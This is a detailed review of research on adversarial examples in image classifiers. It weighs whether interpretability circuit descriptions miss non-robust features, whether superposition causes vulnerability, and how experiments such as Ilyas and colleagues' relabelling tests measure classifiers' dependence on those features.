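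Of the 20 neurons in layer 3b with the strongest connections from these detectors, eight take part in some kind of boundary detection. Many of them respond regardless of which side has the fine detail, which makes sense if they only signal that a boundary is present.

This is a good answer to the charge that researchers find only what they expect, but a weaker one to the argument from non-robust features, which concerns patterns that people cannot recognise even after a search. Anyone can see the difference between sharp feathers and blurred leaves once someone points it out, and photographers already have a word for the blur, *bokeh*. The example was also chosen from the team's successes. In 2020 the team did not yet understand roughly a fifth of the early neurons or most of the later ones, and patterns without a name would be most likely to turn up among those neurons.

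The method may work in cases beyond this example. Splitting the weights into two groups did not require judging what the groups looked like. A researcher could also make the stripes too faint for people to notice and still measure whether a neuron responds. But the researcher would first have to think of the right pattern, and one spread irregularly over thousands of pixels is harder to guess than stripes. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda is unsure whether the features that Ilyas and colleagues found should count as interpretable.

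Both kinds of detector also recur in other networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports close counterparts in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several architectures too, though they call their evidence for universality anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found line features combining into curve features in a vision transformer, which has a very different design. Curve detectors are therefore unlikely to be an accident of InceptionV1. But the recurrence is little evidence that the descriptions are complete, because Ilyas and colleagues also expect different networks to learn similar non-robust features.

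### Weights and responses without an explanation

Olah and colleagues saw no sign that anything other than curves makes a curve detector fire in the weights they could explain, though they could not explain many smaller weights. They conclude that any other stimulus that activates the detector must be rare or have a weaker effect than curves do.

That is a reasonable conclusion about photographs, but an adversary searches for rare inputs and can combine many weak effects. A curve detector reads a 5-by-5 window over the 256 neurons of layer 3a, which gives 6,400 weights after the simplification. In a hypothetical case, 100 of these weights have a size of 1 and the other 6,300 have a size of 0.02. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the small weights contribute about 2.5% of the variance in the detector's total. But if an adversary shifts every input by 0.1 in whichever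 direction raises the total, the large weights add 10 and the small ones add 12.6.

These numbers are invented, and real inputs are not independent. An attacker controls pixels and cannot set each 3a activation separately, so the combined effect of the small weights could be much weaker. But the calculation shows why a description that omits these weights could be nearly perfect on photographs and still fail under attack.

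Researchers can measure what small weights do by pruning them. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes connections from a network while trying to preserve the responses of a chosen feature, which leaves a sparse circuit for that feature. If a curve detector responds to photographs in the same way after losing most of its small weights, those weights contribute little to its responses to photographs. Repeating the comparison on images made to attack the detector would show whether the weights matter for those images, since a circuit that matches the original only on photographs could have lost the connections that an attack exploits.

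Polysemantic neurons are a more familiar obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, their connection stands for 25 possible relationships that can't be considered separately. Olah and colleagues traced one case in which the network seems to move a feature from a dedicated neuron into polysemantic ones. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and no neuron detects cars as purely. The researchers could follow the signal because they had already found the pure version. A feature that was never concentrated in one neuron would have been much harder to trace.

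### From a neuron to a decision

A complete account of the curve detectors would explain why ten neurons fire, but not why InceptionV1 labels a photograph "fire engine". Nanda calls a circuit "end-to-end" only if it runs from the model's input to its output, and notes that the curve circuits do not qualify because they end in a neuron. Olah and colleagues accept that statements about circuits are "much smaller in scope" than statements about a model's behaviour. They chose small circuits because claims about them can be tested rigorously, and they hope researchers will eventually be able to break down claims about behaviour into claims about circuits.

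Their dog-head circuit is closer to the network's classification decision, since ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog. The network has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, instead of looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons combine them. Olah reports that when the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. The neuron therefore affects the label in the way its description predicts. But the experiment does not show how much of that effect comes from visible heads, because removing a neuron removes its response to everything else too.

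Other researchers have looked for the circuit behind each class label. Andrade (2025) pruned a network separately for each class output, first in its final layers and then in the convolutional ones, while adjusting the output to correct for overall shifts in activation. On 30 new images per class, the resulting circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the full network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the circuits for two categories can share less than 1% or more than 99% of their connections.

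Pruning keeps connections that help produce the output, whether or not a person could say what they detect. The resulting sparse circuits are therefore not necessarily understood, and they can contain non-robust features just as easily as curves and fur. They do have fewer parts to explain, so a researcher could try to describe every part of one class's circuit, rebuild it from the descriptions as the team rebuilt the curve detectors, and measure how much of the 47.5% accuracy remained.

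## The view that the described features are themselves the source of brittleness

A third view is that a perturbation could fool a network through the same curve, fur and dog-head features that researchers have already described, so there need not be a separate set of features that people cannot recognise. This would fit the finding that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can move a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations. The published descriptions would be right about what each neuron detects, but would leave out how easily an adversary can disturb the neuron's activation.

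In one version of this view, non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In another, features overlap inside a layer of the network, and a perturbation exploits the overlaps. The two versions are compatible, but they rest on very different evidence.

### Small pieces of recognisable patterns

A cat's whiskers predict the label "cat" well, but they cover few pixels, so a small perturbation can add or erase them. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small fragments of meaningful patterns, such as these whiskers. A perturbation that altered such a fragment would look meaningless on its own. The alternative is that non-robust features respond to artifacts, which are statistical quirks of the dataset unrelated to the visible animal.

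To test this, they trained a classifier to learn only non-robust features. As Ilyas and colleagues had done, they used training images whose only intended link to their labels was an adversarial perturbation. They also needed test images in which only robust features predicted the label. To make each one, they recorded a photograph's activations in the last layer of a robust classifier before its final weighted sum. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the first photograph's label.

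A classifier that had learned only artifacts should do no better than chance on these images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier scored between 21% and 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet-9, a set of small animal pictures in nine classes, it scored between 24% and 31%, compared with 11% for guessing. On ordinary test images, it scored 47% and 49%.

Visible features may have leaked into the training set, so Springer and colleagues also ran a stricter control. They perturbed all the images of each class towards a single wrong class and labelled them as that class. If every dog is labelled "cat", a model that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats, so any visible feature it learns lowers its score. This classifier scored between 11% and 14% on the CIFAR-10 test images and between 22% and 24% on those from ImageNet-9. The CIFAR-10 result is barely above chance, so the evidence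 comes mainly from ImageNet-9, where the classifier did about twice as well as guessing.

The test also leaves open a large role for artifacts. On the new images, the non-robust CIFAR-10 classifier kept about a third of its above-chance accuracy, while an ordinary classifier kept between 55% and 83%. The robust classifier used to make the images is imperfect, so its activations may have passed on some non-robust patterns. The experiment also doesn't identify the fragments. Whiskers and noses are illustrations, and the shared pattern could equally be a faint texture that usually accompanies fur.

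Springer and colleagues also predicted that if different networks learn much the same robust features, a perturbation designed against a slightly robust network should fool other networks more often than one designed against a standard network. They found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong label rarely transferred from a standard model but transferred far more often from a model trained to resist very small perturbations. This suggests that at least some perturbations work through patterns that many networks use, though it doesn't show that a person could name those patterns.

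### How overlap amplifies a perturbation

The other version starts from the interference that superposition causes. If a perturbation changes the strength of each feature i by Δxᵢ, the reading along feature j's direction Wⱼ changes by

Δreading = Δxⱼ + the sum over all other features i of Δxᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)

Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features, and an adversary raises all 51 features by 0.01. The reading of feature j rises by 0.06 instead of 0.01, because the other features add 50 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.05. If some of the overlaps were negative, the adversary could get the same result by lowering those features instead.

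This sixfold gain depends on a limit that applies to each feature separately, as an L-infinity limit does. Under an L2 limit, the adversary has to divide a fixed budget among the features. The best division is proportional to the overlaps, and the gain is then

√(1 + 50 × 0.1²) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22

Raising 51 features by 0.01 each uses an L2 budget of about 0.071. If the features did not overlap, an adversary could use the whole budget on feature j and move its reading by 0.071, already more than 0.06. The best attack on the overlapping features moves it by 0.087. The effect of interference can therefore be large or modest, depending on the attack.

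Real attacks limit changes to pixels, not features. How far a pixel budget can move 51 features at once depends on all the layers before them, and the arithmetic above doesn't determine it. Even a gain of 1.22 could matter if something similar happened in layer after layer, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

They also explain why such overlaps might do little harm on ordinary images. Suppose at most two of the 50 other features are present at a time, each with a strength of 1. They add at most 0.2 to the reading, and the network can remove this error by subtracting 0.25 before the ReLU. But an adversary who raises all 51 features by 0.05 produces a reading of 0.30, which is above the threshold, so the network registers feature j although it is barely present. Training on ordinary images rarely penalizes this error, because such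 images almost never contain 51 faint features in the right combination.

### Toy models with a known amount of overlap

In a real network nobody has a full list of the features, so the first evidence came from a toy model in which the features are known. Elhage and colleagues compress a list of features x into fewer hidden units with a weight matrix W, then try to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

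Each row of WᵀW shows how one recovered feature depends on all the inputs. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, ...). With superposition, it is roughly (1, ε, −ε, ...), and the small entries let an adversary change that feature by changing other inputs. More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because overlapping features can be the best solution even with unlimited data if the features are rarely present.

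Models put more features in superposition when each feature is rarely present. Elhage and colleagues varied how often features were present and attacked the resulting models with L2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. Attacks were hard to find by gradient descent because the ReLUs were usually at zero, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from WᵀW and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

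The arithmetic of the linear readout supports the same conclusion. If features are spread evenly, the L2 gain in a single reading equals the square root of the number of features per dimension. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions has a gain of √2.5, or about 1.6, and a hundred features in 20 dimensions would have one of about 2.2.

Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other theories account for them without it. They noted that it would predict several known facts, including that robust models perform worse on clean data and that attacks transfer between models. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy model, but eliminating it took perturbations of 80% of the input length.

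Gorton and Lewis ran the experiment in both directions, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models, varying the probability that each feature is present from 100% down to 10%, and attacked them with a single gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models placed features in opposite pairs. New models trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs represented fewer features at a given sparsity. In one pair that they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard model as in the robust one.

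Two of Gorton and Lewis's results show that the number of features per dimension doesn't fully determine how robust a model is. The dip at opposite pairs means that a more crowded arrangement can be more robust than a less crowded one. Robust models were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as their total.

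### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predict the direction of an attack as well as its success. Their toy model is a classifier whose inputs list pieces of evidence for several classes. The correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses each input through a small hidden layer with weights Wₑ, then scores each class by projecting the result onto that class's direction w. Because the rule for the correct label is known, they can check whether a perturbation has fooled the network or changed the correct label.

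To turn class j into class k, an adversary wants to raise the score of k relative to that of j. The change in this difference is (wₖ − wⱼ) · Wₑδ, which for a fixed L2 length is largest when

δ is proportional to Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

An input belonging to a third class should therefore change in proportion to the overlap between its direction and wₖ − wⱼ. The attack adds or removes evidence for a class unrelated to either label only because that direction is useful.

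Projected gradient descent found perturbations close to the predicted ones. Their average cosine similarity to the predicted direction (1 is a perfect match) was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The average for random directions was zero.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The formula holds for any linear classifier, with or without superposition, and gradient descent on such a model should find the steepest direction. Researchers who replicated the experiment got similarities of 1.00 by letting the attack run to the end. They also found an almost perfect match when every class had its own dimension, although the attacks then failed to fool the model. The match shows what an attack looks like once the overlaps exist, but the controls are better evidence on whether overlaps make attacks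 succeed.

When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, Stevinson and colleagues report no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any perturbation size they tried. They also forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs alone. And robust accuracy fell as they put more classes into the same space:

| Size of hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
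|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The same model offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights, with seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network fooled the other. When each input tended to occur with a partner, 33% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. If two networks have the same overlaps, the formula gives the same best attack for both, even if one network's directions are a rotated copy of the other's.

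### Disputes over the toy evidence

One objection raised in AI safety forums to the original result of Elhage and colleagues is that the experiment changes two things at once. A network that learns more features packs them more tightly, but it also gives an adversary more features to exploit. The number of features, rather than superposition, could therefore cause the vulnerability.

The later classifier experiments partly answer this. A network with eight classes in two dimensions had a robust accuracy of 11.1%, while one with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2%. The replication found a smaller gap, with accuracies of 18.7% and 70.5%. For this toy task, at least, crowding matters more for robustness than the number of classes.

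Another objection is that the measure of features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units, depends on the scale of the weights. In many ReLU networks, doubling all the weights would quadruple the measure without changing any label. Defenders reply that the toy model uses the same matrix to compress and recover the features, so rescaling the weights would spoil the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure for individual features that doesn't depend on scale, and the two measures broadly agree. The critic who raised the objection accepted that this clarified matters. But the reply covers only the toy model, and the measure can't simply be applied to InceptionV1.

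The critics give most weight to experiments in which deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. If superposition causes brittleness and narrow layers have more of it, the narrow networks should have been less robust. Others doubt that narrow layers do have more superposition, since two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons might have similar amounts whatever their shape. The critics answer that a narrow layer must carry more information per neuron if it represents as much about the image as a wide one. Nobody in the exchange had measured superposition in these networks, so the experiments are weak evidence for either side.

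### Evidence from image classifiers

No one can yet vary superposition alone in a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis varied robustness and looked for an effect on superposition. They took ResNet18 networks, a common type of convolutional classifier, that others had trained on ImageNet to withstand L2 perturbations of size 0, 1, 3 or 5, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations at four stages of each network. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately.

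Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because an autoencoder has more trouble when many features share the same directions. But reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. They could think of no other change that would lower it, but a robust network may also discard some of the detail in an image, and activations that vary in fewer ways are easier to reconstruct whether or not any features overlap. They also describe the networks inconsistently. They report that the stages have between 256 and 2,048 dimensions, which are the widths of a ResNet-50, while a ResNet18 ends in 512.

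In a second experiment, they counted active autoencoder features on clean and attacked images. Projected gradient descent raised the average from about 126 to 351 in the last stage and from 73 to 101 in the stage before it, with smaller increases in earlier stages. One would expect this if the attack nudged many overlapping features at once. But a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step left the last stage almost unchanged, at 128. An autoencoder may also need many features to reconstruct any activations unlike those it was trained on, and a strong attack is designed to produce unusual activations. Comparing attacked images with other unusual images that don't fool the network would help separate these explanations.

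A different measure gave a less tidy picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also start from a sparse autoencoder but calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. They define the effective number of features as

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as four. If one has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

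If superposition were the general cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this number everywhere. It reduced the number in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes, but on two-class tasks the number as much as doubled. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the late ones, and the rise was larger in wider networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and forces it to drop features when it doesn't.

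That might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and strains a network's capacity more than CIFAR-10 does. InceptionV1 would then belong with the cramped networks. This is a guess, because the two groups measured different things, and F counts how many features are in use without measuring the angles between them. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons. Still, their results make it hard to argue that robustness always comes from less superposition.

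Stevinson and colleagues came closer to manipulating overlap directly. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and varied its width to change how much the class directions overlap. For each class other than the original label and the attack's target, they compared the perturbation's push towards that class with the push predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. With 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer grew from 20 dimensions to 100.

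Part of the high correlation is built in. When a network computes ten class scores from two numbers, any change in those numbers moves all ten scores together in a pattern fixed by the classes' directions. The measure shows that attacks have side effects on unrelated classes, but not that these side effects make the attacks work.

The accuracy figures are more informative, and they count against overlap in this layer as the main cause. As the layer widened from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose from 58% to 89%, so the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the nearly flat accuracy under attack as evidence that vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity. It is also evidence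 that removing most of the overlap at the end of the network doesn't make the network robust. The weakness must lie largely in earlier layers, whether or not superposition causes it there.

They allow for this in their conclusion, where they call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability and expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. The final class directions may not be the problem in InceptionV1, because it computes its 1,000 class scores from 1,024 neurons and so has room to keep all the class directions at right angles. The ResNet-18 has only 512 dimensions for the same number of classes.

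In a preliminary test in the same work, Stevinson and colleagues successfully attacked 10,000 images on a larger vision transformer, then replaced the activations of one layer at a time with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. If the attack depended on something the autoencoder's features couldn't express, the reconstruction should have removed it. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from zero to only 1% or 2% at each of three earlier layers and to 11% at the last one. Most of the attack therefore seems to pass through directions in the autoencoder's dictionary. However, nobody has checked that people can understand all 49,152 entries in that dictionary, and some could be the non-robust features that the circuits are said to miss.

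### Weak features or overlapping features

If adversarial training does reduce superposition in some networks, there are at least two possible reasons. The overlaps between features might be what makes a network vulnerable, so training removes them. Or training might discard non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. Elimadi (2026) argues for the second explanation in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units.

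The main experiment has 30 strong features, which stand for robust features, and 70 weak ones, which stand for non-robust features. When a strong feature is present, its value can reach 6, while a weak one never exceeds 0.2. Elimadi trained models with and without attacks at four levels of sparsity and counted a feature as dropped if the length of its column in W was below 0.01. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time. The standard models dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

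The contrast between the two kinds of training is real, but the exact match depends heavily on the chosen amplitudes. The attack budget is 10% of the average input length, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. For the sparsity levels in the experiment, the budget is therefore about 0.9 to 1.4, several times the largest value a weak feature can have. At the highest sparsity level, a typical input contains three strong features and seven weak ones. Erasing all seven weak features takes an L2 change of about 0.5, well within the budget. The same budget can change a strong feature by only about a sixth.

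Dropping the weak features also barely increases the model's loss. The loss is the squared error of the model's reconstruction, so a thirtyfold difference in amplitude becomes a 900-fold difference in loss. At the highest sparsity level, dropping all 70 weak features adds about 0.25 to the average loss, while dropping one strong feature adds about 3.3. With a gap this wide, almost any pressure to drop features would lead the model to drop the same 70. Elimadi acknowledges that the models can be sensitive to the ratio. Repeating the experiment with ratios between 1 and 30 would show whether the clean division persists when some features are only slightly weaker than others.

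In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the ratio was 1 and all 100 features had the same distribution. Adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training did. Nothing in the data made one feature less robust than another, so the explanation for the main experiment can't fully explain this result. The harm caused by overlap might account for the additional dropped features.

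Elimadi proposes that interference between features adds to the direct damage that an attack does to a weak feature, and reports that dropped features had more harmful overlaps than retained ones. The printed formula for interference doesn't support that comparison. W has 20 rows, one for each hidden unit, and 100 columns, one for each feature. The formula uses WWᵀ, a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden units, but comparing features requires the 100-by-100 matrix WᵀW. The next step averages the result over dropped and retained features, which is impossible with only 20 entries. The error may be only in the notation and not in the code, but the printed formula can't produce the reported averages.

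Using the right matrix would still leave two further problems. First, the paper describes normalising W before calculating the overlaps. A dropped feature's column has almost zero length, so scaling it to unit length makes its tiny remaining weights look like a meaningful direction. Second, the formula adds positive and negative overlaps together. Elimadi takes totals near −1 as a sign that the retained features form opposite pairs, but in the pentagon, each feature's overlaps with the other four also add up to −1.

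The main result, that adversarial training drops the weak features, doesn't depend on this formula. It suggests that the non-robust-feature and superposition accounts may be compatible. A standard model keeps many weak features because they are useful on clean data, and it has to overlap them to fit them in. Adversarial training removes them, which shrinks the overlaps. If so, the lower superposition that Gorton and Lewis infer in robust networks would not show that superposition had caused the vulnerability. An experiment with 100 hidden units could help separate the two accounts, because no features would then need to overlap. If adversarial training still dropped the same 70 features, interference would not be needed to explain their loss.

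### What the circuits would be missing

On the interference account, the curve circuit's many small unexplained weights might exist because the neurons in layer 3a share directions with features unrelated to curves. The weights might then carry no undiscovered feature for researchers to look for. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such weights as a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, rather than to tracing why it gave one particular answer.

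Such weights would serve no purpose, but they would still affect the network's answers under attack. A complete description of the circuit would have to include them, perhaps as a table of overlaps between features that already have names. Compiling it would be tedious but would need no new concepts. If the missing-feature view is right, tracing an attack back through the small weights would instead lead to an undescribed direction that predicts the label on ordinary images.

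The interference account also has to explain why classifiers can learn to label ordinary photographs from adversarial perturbations alone. If the overlaps were accidents of one network, a second network should learn nothing useful from them. Gorton and Lewis reply that a perturbation contains an interfering mixture of useful features, and the transfer experiments show how two networks could come to share overlaps. But those experiments tested whether an attack on one network fools another, not whether a new network can learn the correct classes from the attacks, which is harder to explain.

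The word "robust" also means different things in the two accounts. Ilyas and colleagues treat robustness as a property of a function of the image. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how its direction is oriented relative to the boundaries between classes. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a neuron's activation, including any interference from other features, is also a function of the image. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a curve detector that picks up faint signals from 50 other features could count as non-robust even if it is useful only for detecting curves.

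## How much accuracy depends on non-robust features

Whichever view of non-robust features is right, a circuit description that omits them has a serious gap only if they do much of the work on ordinary images. "Much of the work" can mean several things:

- stand-alone accuracy, which a classifier could reach with non-robust features and nothing else
- accuracy loss, the drop when a classifier has to do without them
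- decision share, the portion of the evidence for one particular answer that comes from them

Different measures of how much a classifier depends on non-robust features can give very different results. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak, non-robust inputs alone give 99.9% accuracy, and removing them lowers accuracy by only five percentage points. Yet they determine the output in nearly every case where the robust input disagrees with them.

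### Images rebuilt from a model's activations

Most of the evidence comes from training sets that Ilyas and colleagues made out of CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a collection of animal photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. In one construction, they tried to keep only what a robust model represents. They rebuilt each training photograph x in the same way as the test images of Springer and colleagues, adjusting an unrelated photograph until its last-layer activations g in the robust model nearly matched those of x:

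minimise over x′: ‖ g(x′) − g(x) ‖

Ilyas and colleagues gave the rebuilt image x′ the label of x. If the robust model doesn't represent some pattern, changing that pattern doesn't help the search. The pattern should therefore stay as it was in the starting photograph, where it is unrelated to the new label. The researchers had to assume this because they had no list of the patterns the model doesn't represent.

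They then trained a classifier on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, with no defence, and tested it on unaltered photographs. As a control, they also rebuilt images from a standard model's activations. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L2 limit 0.25 | Accuracy at L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
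| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from robust model, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from standard model, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The classifier trained on images rebuilt from the robust model was much less fragile than a standard one, although it was trained without adversarial examples. Fragility therefore depends partly on the patterns available in the training images. The classifier's clean accuracy was 85.4%, about ten points below that of a standard classifier. At least half of that drop comes from rebuilding the images rather than from removing non-robust features, because the robust model that supplied the activations reaches only 90.8% itself.

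The rebuilt images also contain some non-robust features. At the larger limit, the new classifier has less than a third of the robust model's accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) retested classifiers of this kind with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. One classifier they cite had 14.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 12.4% under AutoAttack, with an L-infinity limit of four brightness steps. Some of the 85.4% may therefore still come from non-robust features, which would make the true loss larger than the measured one.

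In the control, the rebuilt images tend to look like the starting photograph, so most of the labels would seem wrong to a person. A classifier trained on them still reached 87.7% accuracy. This figure may overstate how accurate a classifier can be using non-robust features alone, because the search had no limit on how far it could change the pixels and may have left visible traces of x. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, accuracy fell to 45.6%, perhaps because the images were too unlike photographs.

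### Images relabelled after an attack

The other construction limits the change to each image. For a photograph x, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class t and searched for the perturbed image that a standard model most confidently assigned to t:

minimise over x′ with ‖ x′ − x ‖ ≤ ε: L(x′, t)

L is the model's loss, and ε is the L2 limit on the perturbation, set to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. Either limit allows every pixel value to shift by about two brightness steps. Each perturbed image was labelled t, and a new classifier was trained on these images and tested on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

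They chose the target class in two ways. In random relabelling, each image gets a random class. In fixed relabelling, each image gets the class after its own in the list, so every dog in CIFAR-10 is labelled "frog".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

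Scores on CIFAR-10 are easier to interpret than scores on Restricted ImageNet. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58% if the test set has equally many images from each class. Training did not reward the new classifiers for doing this, because random relabelling makes all nine labels equally common, and under fixed relabelling no picture of a dog keeps the label "dog".

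Under the random relabelling, a visible dog doesn't help predict the label, so the classifier can mostly ignore it. The fixed relabelling makes the dog point to the wrong class, as in the stricter control of Springer and colleagues, so 43.7% is the more cautious estimate of the accuracy possible from non-robust features alone.

The fixed set also shows that the new classifier learned more from the perturbation than from the visible object. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, it gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label, which the visible object had in training, 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to make the perturbations, the new classifier instead gave the true label for only 5.8% of photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%. A small perturbation therefore outweighs the visible object only if it comes from a model that responds to non-robust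 features.

The classifiers also scored 55% (random) and 44% (fixed) on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected test photographs, so the results don't depend on quirks of the original test set. The experiment is convincing evidence that non-robust features can support accuracy on their own, at least for small images. The makeup of the perturbations is less clear. Gorton and Lewis interpret them as mixtures of interfering features.

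### Visible signal in the perturbations

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses to this work published in the online journal *Distill*, measured how much visible signal the attack adds to the relabelled images. Goh first trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10. This classifier computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each of the ten classes. Goh could calculate the robustness of these sums exactly, and proved that all ten were robust at an L2 limit of 0.25. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten sums as features.

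With random relabelling, Goh's classifier scored 23.5% on unaltered photographs. With fixed relabelling, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the random relabelling result should be treated with caution, but that the fixed result probably comes mostly from non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said this concern was one of their main reasons for making the fixed set.

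Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. After subtracting the 10% due to chance from both figures, the robust features support about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 accuracy. Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because a deep network might find robust signals that a linear one misses. But the perturbations in the training set could be twice as large as the limit for which Goh proved robustness, so some of the ten features may be non-robust at that size.

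The 23.5% is the accuracy a classifier could get from leaked robust signal alone. The network trained on all the relabelled images may have used that signal a lot, a little or not at all, with the same score in each case. The same difficulty applies to non-robust features.

In another response, Eric Wallace suggested that the new classifier learns by copying the old one through the labels, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiments work across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It must be copying features, they argued, and those features must be useful on unaltered photographs, since they help the new network classify them. That seems right, and it means the perturbations contain patterns that the first network responds to and that help to classify real photographs.

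### Perturbations that teach nothing

A standard model can also be vulnerable in ways that have no bearing on its accuracy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool one network while leaving others unaffected. Nakkiran trained a target network f and ten more networks fᵢ of the same design from different random starting weights, then chose perturbations to minimise

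L(f, x′, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class t, and the second keeps the other ten on the true class y. Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on a freshly trained network and repeated the fixed relabelling experiment. With an L2 limit of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
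| Fools a new network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| True labels, after training on relabelled images | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Shifted labels, after training on relabelled images | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new attack works almost every time on its target but hardly ever on another network, and a classifier trained on the relabelled images learns only from the visible objects. The perturbations exploit something peculiar to f that doesn't help classify photographs. But the second term also rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident of the true class. The perturbed images may therefore contain extra non-robust signal for that class, which would help the classifier link the visible objects to the shifted labels.

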